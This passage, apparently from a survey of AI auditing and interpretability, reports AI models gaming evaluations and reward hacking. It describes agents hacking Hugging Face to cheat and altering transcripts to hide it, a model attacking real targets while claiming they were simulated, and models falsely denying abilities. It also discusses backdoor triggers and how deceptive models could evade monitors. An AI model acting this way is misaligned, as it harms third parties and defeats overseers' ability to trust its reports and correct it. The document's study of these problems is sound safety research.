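The method is also impractical to apply to every step of a long transcript, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Auditors have to choose which steps to examine and may miss important ones.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

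Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* traces this experiment to evidence that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training and became active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the researchers built steering vectors from such features, and also from pairs of prompts that presented the same scenario as fictional or real. With the vectors applied, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

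The experiment gives a good reason to doubt that the 0% shows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not recognise the tests. If the model would have behaved well either way, suppressing that recognition should not have changed its behaviour. The black-box tests alone could not have revealed this problem, although more realistic tests might have.

However, the vectors may have changed more than the model's recognition that it was being tested. A feature for suspicious content may also help a model detect manipulation, and one for AI safety may help it retrieve reasons against blackmail. Weakening either feature could cause bad behaviour even if the model still recognised the test. Steering can also disrupt a model generally by pushing its activations into states that never occur in normal use. The 8% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave with real users.

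Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by steering with unrelated vectors of the same size. If that raised misbehaviour just as much, general disruption would be the likely cause. They could also make the scenarios more realistic without steering the activations. A similar rise in misbehaviour would then strengthen the case that awareness of the test had been holding it down, because any side effects of this change would probably differ from those of steering.

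Anthropic now has an investigator with interpretability tools review its audit transcripts, and a judge score each one for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell whether the model would have behaved better or worse if it had been unaware of the test.

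### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

Developers also want to detect known kinds of bad behaviour with little computation. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for this by trying to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They compared features from a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model.

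The team expected the probe to do well on familiar examples because it had learned from labelled ones. They thought a method using a few meaningful features might generalise better because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They tested both methods on prompts from other datasets and with unfamiliar jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Some harmless prompts were meant to look harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but asked only for synonyms of its main words.

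The results were the opposite of what the team expected. The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect. The best single feature could not separate even the training examples well. With about 20 features, the method worked on familiar prompts but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

This was partly because the autoencoder had lost information. The team trained another probe on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt from its features. On familiar test prompts, this probe's AUC was only about 0.002 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower.

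Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the features that best separated harmless from harmful prompts. The researchers fixed this and similar faults before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could uncover such accidental patterns about as well, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve the set's performance.

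After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still considered the autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on both AuditBench and natural language autoencoders, disagreed with the DeepMind team's reading of its experiment. Marks argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better detectors, so the result did not show that the list was bad. Marks also argued that using a probe only as a detector is not interpretability. On that view, the probe's success suggests that developers need interpretability of any kind less than they thought. A member of the team replied that harmful intent is a concept developers care about, and that such a large gap meant the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts for detecting it.

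The comparison is most relevant to detecting something that developers can already label. They could collect thousands of harmful requests because they knew what one looked like. An auditor searching for an unknown aim has no such examples, and so can't train a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders might still be useful in that search, but they provided little benefit in AuditBench and did not reliably help agents find the altered Haiku model's motive.

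### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning a high score on a task without doing what the developers wanted, such as by copying an answer key. Developers know many examples of it, so they can train probes to detect it. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, applied this approach to three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

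Those rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently, and reasoning about hidden tests. Such behaviour makes a score misleading but is much less serious than breaking into a computer to steal the answers.

The researchers found a direction in the activations by taking the average difference between the activations on two groups of simple, artificial programming examples. They then searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage explained how manufacturers might design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in its pictures. The direction therefore seems to represent something more general than a style of programming.

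Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that another language model missed when reading the written reasoning, and that they generalized well beyond their training data. A probe also takes much less compute than a second language model, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. This matters when developers have too many transcripts for people to read, as in an Anthropic investigation that Goodfire says covered 481 million transcripts.

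Transcripts can be misleading. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. According to Goodfire, models involved in the incident tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done. A monitor that reads activations as the model runs would not have to rely on transcripts.

The evidence supports the claim that a signal associated with cheating accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire makes the stronger claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking, but a model could represent the similarity between its action and cheating without deciding to deceive anyone. Developers can use the probes without settling this question. They can pause a suspicious run, look for a task that is impossible or badly designed, and repair it before training continues.

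### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then normal for these tests, and the safeguards against misuse for hacking were off.

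Researchers at the institute recreated the situation in simulations and compared what the model did with what it said. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

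These findings are black-box evidence, drawn from the model's actions, written reasoning and answers, but they are enough to show that developers can't excuse the attacks just because the model wrote that nobody real was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

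It is less clear why Mythos 5 gave that reason. The model may have believed the reason at the time and reached a different conclusion when asked directly, or it may have produced an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. Internal evidence could help distinguish these explanations, for example by showing that the model represented its targets as real while writing that they were simulated. Anthropic's interpretability team helped investigate the incident, but Anthropic's general finding that Mythos 5 can represent its own actions as transgressive doesn't establish what the model represented during these attacks.

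The newer models behaved better in the same scenario, but the reason is similarly uncertain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about it. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. Developers could investigate by suppressing the newer models' recognition of the test, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, and checking whether the attacks return. Suppression could have the same side effects as before, so developers would also need evidence from more realistic simulations.

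### Planted behaviours and aims that arise in training

AuditBench can report success rates because its creators trained a known hidden behaviour into each model. This training may also make the behaviour easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such narrow training changes a small part of a model's representations and leaves interpretable traces. An aim that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely.

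Planted behaviours also have short descriptions, because someone had to write one to train the model. The altered Haiku model was even trained on documents about a study of its own motive. When the natural language autoencoder named that motive, it could use a concept the model had learned in words. An aim that arose by accident might have no such description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related concern that a model may be unable to put some of its internal information into words. Their example is a trigger for planted bad behaviour, which a mechanistic method might detect even though the model can't describe it.

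Planted behaviours might in some respects be harder to find than natural ones. The strictest training in AuditBench penalised models for confessing, whereas a model that acquired a bad behaviour by accident may not have been trained to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training produces models most like future ones. They recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, since a tool that works on document-trained models can fail on the others.

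AuditBench's scoring also differs from a real audit, because an agent makes ten guesses and loses nothing if nine are wrong. A developer who received ten such guesses about a new model would have to investigate each one without knowing whether any was true. The benchmark therefore measures how often auditors find a hidden behaviour that is present, but gives little evidence of how often they would report one in a model that has none.

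Discoveries in real models that other evidence confirms can compensate for some of these weaknesses. Opus 4.6 had a habit of answering in Russian that nobody had planted as a test, and the faulty training examples supported the explanation researchers had drawn from the model's activations. But such cases can't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many other faults the audit missed.

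## Worst-case assurance compared with average performance

Developers whose audit has found nothing still have to decide what to claim about the model. They might describe how well it usually performs, state an upper limit on how often it fails in some rare and serious way, or say that it will not fail on any input. Ordinary tests are good evidence of usual performance. Supporting a limit on rare failures takes far more tests, and testing almost never justifies a claim about every input.

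### Three claims and their formulas

Let *M* be a model, *X* the set of all inputs it could receive, and *D* a distribution that gives each input *x* in *X* a probability. *L* is a loss, a number that grows as an output gets worse. *C* equals 1 if an output counts as the failure in question and 0 otherwise.

- Expected loss: E[*L*(*M*(*x*))], for *x* drawn from *D*
- Probability of a rare failure: *p* = Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], for *x* drawn from *D*
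- No failure on any input: *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 0 for every *x* in *X*

Training lowers the expected loss, which hardly reflects rare failures. Suppose the medical model has a loss of about 1 on ordinary cases but recommends a lethal dose once in ten million cases, with a loss of 1,000. These failures add only 0.0001 to the average loss, so a trainer who watched the average would probably never notice them.

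In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) explain why developers should care about failures that never occur during training. A released model may handle many more inputs than it did in training. Those inputs may also differ from the ones in training, which is Lipton's problem of transferability, and an attacker may change them on purpose.

The expected loss and the probability of failure both depend on *D*. If people start using the model differently, both numbers can change even though the model hasn't. A claim about every input would still hold after any such change.

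### What clean tests can establish

Suppose developers draw *n* test inputs independently from *D* and the model passes every test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 failures in 100,000 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that still allows 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but these tests can't establish that. Developers would need 300 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day.

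The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, its failure rates in the two can differ, and passing every test gives an upper bound only on the rate in tests. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had this problem.

The bound also gives little protection against a secret trigger. Suppose the model fails only when its input contains one particular string of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵ such strings, or about 3 × 10²³. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about ten million years to try them all. If ordinary users never type the string, the bound of 3/*n* remains correct for them, but someone who knows the string can make the model fail every time.

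If no input is more than *k* times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *k* × *p*, because each failing input contributes at most *k* times as much to the rate. If *k* is 10, developers can allow for the difference by running ten times as many tests. But if the tests drew five-token strings at random and an attacker always sends the trigger, *k* is about 3 × 10²³, and no feasible number of tests would be enough.

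### Questions about the whole model

Developers might avoid this problem by looking for the trigger inside the model. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger uses "worst-case transparency" to mean the ability to answer questions about an entire model, such as "does X exist in the model anywhere?" Best-case transparency means explaining one part that researchers choose, such as a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens).

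A worst-case question might be whether the model knows a certain fact, or whether any part of it searches for ways to achieve a goal. A list of the model's features could answer such a question only if it were complete. Hubinger has in mind cases where developers would recognise a property if they saw it, but have no input that would reveal it. Deceptive alignment is the main example, because a deceptively aligned model might misbehave only in situations that developers can't simulate.

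One reader objected that "best-case" and "worst-case" are confusing names and suggested "partial" and "comprehensive". These are better descriptions, because Hubinger's distinction concerns how much of the model researchers understand, whereas a worst case usually means the most harmful input. Knowing what a model contains may not show how harmful its outputs can be. A model might contain instructions for making a poison and still refuse every request for them. It might also produce a harmful answer through an unexpected combination of parts that each look harmless. Developers who show that a structure is absent must therefore also show that the harmful behaviour depends on it.

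Hubinger arranges the problems into eight levels, which fit into a grid.

| What researchers must understand | The trained model | How training produced it | Either, with tools that still work after developers train on their results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen parts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| The whole model, if it isn't trying to evade the tools | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is trying to evade them | Included in level 7 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

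The last column is necessary because, as Olah and his co-authors noted, a model trained on a tool's results may learn only to look right. For example, if developers trained a model until a tool no longer detected an interest in gold coins, the model might still have that interest in a form the tool couldn't detect. In 2022 Hubinger thought researchers had made essentially no progress on this problem, even for chosen parts of a model.

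Hubinger thinks a solution to alignment would be within reach at level 6. Developers could then train a model to have the properties they wanted throughout, as long as it never became deceptive. They could prevent deception by using the same tools to rule out something it requires, such as planning far ahead. This would work only if the model couldn't become deceptive in some other way.

Models that try to evade the tools come last because they are more capable opponents than gradient descent, which the tools have to withstand at level 6. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights during training in small, simple steps that researchers might learn to follow. A deceptive model could be at least as intelligent as a person. It could evade the tools without knowing how its thoughts are encoded in its activations, by resolving to behave well until something very strange happened and reconsidering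 only then. Hubinger compares this with people learning to fool a lie detector by changing how they think.

Hubinger acknowledges an argument for the opposite ranking, which is that gradient descent can change a model's weights directly and training uses much more computing power than the model has when it runs. Hubinger still expects the deceptive model to be harder. Hubinger's ranking is one researcher's forecast, but it points to a practical difficulty with levels 4 and 5, because tools that work only on honest models are hard to rely on when developers can't tell whether their model is honest.

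The reader who proposed the new names also doubted that progress in understanding chosen parts of a network would help much with understanding the whole. Hubinger had described researchers understanding more and more pieces until none were left. The reader expected that understanding the whole network would need different principles, starting with a way to identify sections that affect the rest only through a few known channels. With such a method, researchers could rule out unexpected interactions without checking every combination of parts.

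### Searching for inputs that cause failure

Developers can also use adversarial search, in which people or programs look directly for an input that makes the model fail. Some methods use another language model to write the attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the model's weights to calculate which replacement tokens are most likely to produce the unwanted answer, tries some of them, and repeats.

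Adversarial search works on the largest models because testers only need to run the model, or have its weights if the search uses gradients. A single counterexample disproves a claim about every input. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, the attack was enough to show that it could do so, without a theory of its internals.

A failed search is much weaker evidence, since another method might have succeeded. According to Wu and Hilton, training a model on the bad inputs that one method finds generally gives weak protection against other methods. They also describe a case in which no known method could succeed. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into one of 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. If a model computed this function, finding an input that produced a chosen number would be computationally infeasible. But anyone could estimate the probability of that number,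 about 1 in 10⁷⁷, by treating the outputs as random.

Some researchers search for harmful activations instead of harmful text. They change a model's activations until it fails, then train it to resist the change. This can work when searching over text would be too hard. However, it may be unclear whether any real input could produce those activations, so a failure found this way doesn't prove that users are at risk.

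### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof can show that a model never fails, but the simplest proof checks every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested whether understanding a model could make the proof shorter.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,300 weights. A computer could check all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. Checking every input soon becomes impractical for longer inputs, because each extra number makes the check take more than 64 times as long.

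The researchers then worked out how the transformers found the largest number. The transformers gave more attention to larger numbers, and increasing a number by one multiplied its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. The transformers then copied the number that received the most attention to the output. The order of the numbers hardly mattered.

Gross and colleagues used this account to reduce the number of cases. They proved that a transformer of this kind must be right about an input of four different numbers if it is right about certain simpler inputs, which have the same largest number and the same last number but contain no more than three different numbers. A shorter proof also grouped together all the numbers well below the largest, since these receive little attention.

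Whenever a proof left part of the model unexplained, the researchers assumed that this part reduced accuracy as much as possible. The resulting accuracy figure is therefore a guaranteed minimum.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
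| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group the smaller numbers, with a cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the compute of the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But it leaves about 790,000 of the possible inputs without a guarantee. Gross and colleagues were proving a minimum for average accuracy, not a claim about every input. The models got about 13,000 inputs wrong on average, so at least some of the models could not have been proved correct on every input.

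Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that matched the explanation more closely, so the method is useful for checking explanations as well as models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation that researchers obtained by other means.

The main obstacle to guarantees for larger models is the accumulation of small errors. The transformers' attention depends on the product of several tables of numbers. When the researchers simplified that product directly, the error was small. When they simplified each table separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the calculated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless.

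The errors did not combine so badly in the actual models, but proving this requires a reason why they did not. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason. In a large language model, such errors could build up across many layers. The researchers suggest that future work could assume typical errors instead of the worst possible ones, but the results would then lack the certainty of a proof.

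### Estimates of failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund the work on compact proofs, has taken this approach. It looks for heuristic explanations, which use a network's structure to estimate its behaviour without proving that the estimate is right. For example, such an explanation may treat two errors as independent until someone finds a reason they are connected.

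These explanations don't have to be understandable to people. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows for an explanation as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use it to calculate how often the network fails.

ARC wants these calculations to avoid assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Ordinary tests depend on this assumption, and a deceptive model could exploit it.

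Wu and Hilton, both then at ARC, tried several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of computer code. For each model and distribution, they estimated how often the model would output each of 256 unlikely tokens next. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They measured these by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

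The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs from a new distribution *q* that made the target token *t* more likely, then corrected for the change from the original distribution *P*:

Pr[*M*(*x*) = *t*] = E[(*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × **1**(*M*(*x*) = *t*)], for *x* drawn from *q*

Here **1** equals 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. If the new distribution makes an input a thousand times more likely, that input counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is correct on average. But the method has to find inputs that produce the target, so it has the same weakness as adversarial search and could not estimate the SHA-256 probability.

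Another method, which needed no such examples, recorded the model's activations on about 65,000 ordinary inputs and split each set into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, which gave about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and calculated how many would produce the target. The method assumes the two parts are independent. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

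Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined these methods on similar small transformers. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero because it had found no examples. This would be dangerous in a safety test, because a developer might conclude that the failure can't happen. The method that recombined activations tended to overestimate the probability.

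Parulekar and Liu developed a method that approaches a rare event in stages. With nine stages that each pass one case in ten, the final probability is one in a billion, though no stage is hard to sample. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, their method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might accept the recombination method's false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers.

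These experiments differ greatly from the situations that concern developers most. Wu and Hilton chose each input token independently and studied only one token of output, which a developer could easily block. Serious failures are more likely to involve long answers or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that researchers could define such failures precisely by having a second model judge the output, for instance by asking it whether code contains a bug.

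### ARC's work in 2026

ARC has since turned to simpler networks, hoping to develop methods that will later work on larger ones. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (May 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention. (This is a different Wu from Hilton's co-author.) The networks had random weights and 256 units in each layer.

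The method starts with the mean and covariance of the possible inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes these statistics, without running any input through the network. More detailed versions also track how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution.

For the same amount of computing, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of ordinary sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. For rare outputs, the method used roughly the computing power needed for 5,700 samples to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, whereas that many samples would almost always include no such output.

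The networks in this study were untrained, so the researchers could treat their weights as random. Training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't take into account. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, but the contest also uses random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

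The Alignment Research Center's own attempts to explain trained networks show how hard this is. *AlgZoo* describes small networks that find the second-largest number in a sequence. The researchers used the weights of a 10-parameter network to calculate that it makes about one error in 13,000 cases, and they believe they more or less fully understand a 32-parameter network. They found that some units in a 432-parameter network keep track of the largest number so far, but they could not fully explain that network.

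Gross and colleagues' transformers are much larger, but ARC sets a different standard. It wants an estimate at least as accurate as sampling would give for the same amount of computation, whereas a valid compact proof may still guarantee an accuracy far below the model's true accuracy.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes how the methods might eventually make a powerful model safe. Developers would monitor training and record new structure as it formed. An algorithm would use this record to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would continue training until the estimate was acceptably low.

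ARC wants to watch training because examining a finished model may not be enough. Theoretical results show that even someone with full access to a model can't efficiently find some planted behaviours. A record of how the weights changed during training might provide the missing information, but someone who receives only the finished weights wouldn't have that record.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that scheming may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out. The algorithm that produces explanations would have to include scheming without also trying to explain every other detail irrelevant to performance. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that ARC now had much clearer answers to most such questions.

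Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan requires every regular pattern in a computation to have a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also requires that finding the explanation not be much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

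### Whether a release decision needs a claim about every input

Otte wanted safety-related models to be correct for all possible inputs, but ARC plans only to make the probability of catastrophe acceptably low. This weaker goal would be sufficient in many cases. For example, if a doctor reviews every answer from the medical model and catches 99% of its dangerous mistakes, the hospital can tolerate a failure rate 100 times higher than it could without the doctor.

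When even one failure would be a catastrophe, the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. A model used 100 million times a day is used 36.5 billion times a year. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, developers would need a failure rate below about 1 in 3.7 trillion uses. Supporting that claim with ordinary testing would require about 11 trillion tests without a failure. Even the rarest outputs that Wu and Hilton studied, at 1 in a billion, would occur about once every ten days at this scale.

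These figures still assume that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. An attacker might, and a model with a hidden aim might wait for a suitable opportunity. Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could deal with deceptive alignment by estimating the chance of a catastrophe under a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive after release. The definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict, because otherwise the model might satisfy it by accident on some strange input.

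An upper limit on the probability of failure can become a claim about every input if the input distribution is broad enough. Suppose the developers give each five-token string the same probability, about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. If they could show that the total probability of failure was lower than this, no string could cause a failure, because one failing string would contribute that much by itself. They would need a rigorous proof, since an estimate with even a small error could miss one string.

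Developers can sometimes guarantee safety for every input by restricting what the model can do. If a hospital's software lets a medical model choose only from 200 approved questions, the model can't recommend a lethal dose, whatever its input or weights. It could still choose the wrong question and miss a dangerous illness. Such restrictions are also much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which people value because it can write software and carry out tasks that nobody listed in advance.

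## Listing a model's dangerous capabilities

Nobody lists a general-purpose model's tasks in advance, so its developers have to find out after training what it can do. They worry most about abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as creating a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. One ambitious plan was to list everything a model represents internally and search that list for dangerous capabilities. In practice, developers mostly test for one ability at a time.

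### What counts as a capability

A capability is something a model can do under some achievable conditions, which may include clever prompts, extra tools or further training. A propensity is what it tends to do under given conditions. A medical model that could explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but refuses whenever anyone asks, has the capability and only a weak propensity to use it.

A model's refusals protect people only until someone trains them away. O'Brien et al. (2025) note that existing safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, which anyone can attempt if the model's weights are public. *Position* (2026) therefore treats capability control as a separate goal from alignment and proposes hard limits that hold even when someone tries to get around them.

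A model's own account of its abilities is poor evidence. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude models sometimes said they lacked an ability, instead of refusing, when given a harmful version of a task they could otherwise perform. A tester who believed them would have mistaken a weak propensity to do the task for an inability to do it.

A dangerous capability requires more than knowledge. The medical model might know many facts about a virus and still be unable to plan the laboratory work or notice that a step had failed. An internal feature is even weaker evidence of a capability. If a feature becomes active on texts about biological weapons, the model distinguishes that subject from others, but refusing harmful requests may require the same distinction.

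### Known dangers and unknown ones

Developers can write tests for dangers they have thought of. For instance, testers check whether a model can break into computers by setting it puzzles in which it has to retrieve hidden data. Discovering a capability that nobody has thought of is harder, because there is no test for it.

Developers can partly automate this search. In 2022 Anthropic had language models write more than 150 evaluations, which uncovered behaviours that researchers had not seen. In March 2026 it described a method for finding categories of user request that make a model act out of character. Both methods find things a model does when prompted, so they could miss an ability it rarely shows.

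White-box research has a similar division. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start with a concept and look for the part of a network that corresponds to it, as they do with probes. Or they can break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guesses. Only the second approach could reveal something the researchers had not already thought of.

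### The plan to list every feature

The second approach led to a proposal known as enumerative safety. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, finds it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic. The section of that paper on strategy suggests that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about all of them at once. Let *F* be the set of all the model's features, and let *P*(*f*) mean that feature *f* is of some dangerous kind. The safety claim is then

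*P*(*f*) is false for every *f* in *F*.

This is a claim about the whole model, like those in Hubinger's worst-case transparency. Reviewers reading the list might also find dangers that nobody had anticipated.

The 2022 paper already recognised that this simple version is the wrong goal. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, even to follow the plot of a novel. A more useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. Showing this requires both a list of features and an account of how they interact.

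Superposition makes it hard even to produce the list. A layer with *d* neurons has *d*-dimensional activations, so at most *d* directions can all be at right angles to one another. But a network can store more than *d* features if their directions overlap slightly. The features then can't each have their own neuron, so researchers can't list them by listing the neurons.

In two dimensions, for example, a network can represent five features as arrows spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Measuring the activation along one arrow also picks up some of each neighbouring feature, in proportion to cos 72°, or about 0.31. If all five features were usually active together, the readings would be badly muddled. If each is rare, two neighbours are seldom active at once, so the network can represent three more features than it has dimensions, with occasional errors. In the 2022 experiments,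 small networks with two dimensions and five features represented only the two most important features when features were often active, and more when they were rare.

Language models deal with a huge number of rare subjects, which favors representing more features than there are neurons. As a result, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and researchers can't work out how many features there are by counting neurons. They can't remove features one at a time either, because removing one direction removes part of the others. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads also respond to several things, so a list of heads would not help.

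Developers could try to train models without superposition, but according to the 2022 paper, this would probably cause a large loss of performance. They can instead try to recover the features after training, using sparse autoencoders.

### What a sufficient list would need

Besides being complete, the list would need correct labels, and reviewers would have to know what the features can do in combination.

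Finding more features helps make the list complete, but according to the DeepMind essay, it is probably not enough. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A large autoencoder might list nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square", instead of the six features the model uses. The longer list would describe the model less well. At the extreme, an autoencoder could have one entry for every piece of text it had seen, which would explain nothing.

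Some abilities may have no corresponding feature. A chess program could move its knights correctly because many small parts of it make legal moves more likely, without any part that represents the rule. The essay grants that models represent many things as directions in their activations. Enumerative safety needs the stronger assumption that models represent everything this way, and that a person can understand each direction by itself.

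Feature labels, which researchers usually get from a language model, can also be wrong. If a million features have labels and 90% of the labels are right, 100,000 are wrong, and nobody knows which. If 1,000 of the million features are relevant to making a weapon and the errors are spread evenly, about 100 of them are mislabelled.

A label can also be right for one use of a feature and wrong for another. The DeepMind researcher found features in small models that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that activated these features most strongly suggested narrower meanings, so a label based on those texts would have missed this role.

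Combinations are the hardest part to check. From 1,000 relevant features, one can choose

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

different sets of three. A reviewer who judged one set every second, without sleeping, would need more than five years. Most sets would be irrelevant, and an account of the model's circuits might rule out large groups of them at once, but the list of features does not provide that account. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, makes a related objection to enumerative safety, which is that risk often comes from high-level behaviour, not from individual features.

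### What *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted

The best-known attempt to extract features from a large model dates from May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They studied activations from the middle of the model and trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Training minimised

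‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)‖*W*ᵢ‖,

where *x* is the original activation and *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Each *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of one feature, and *W*ᵢ is its direction. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the listed features did not explain. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only roughly 12 million did.

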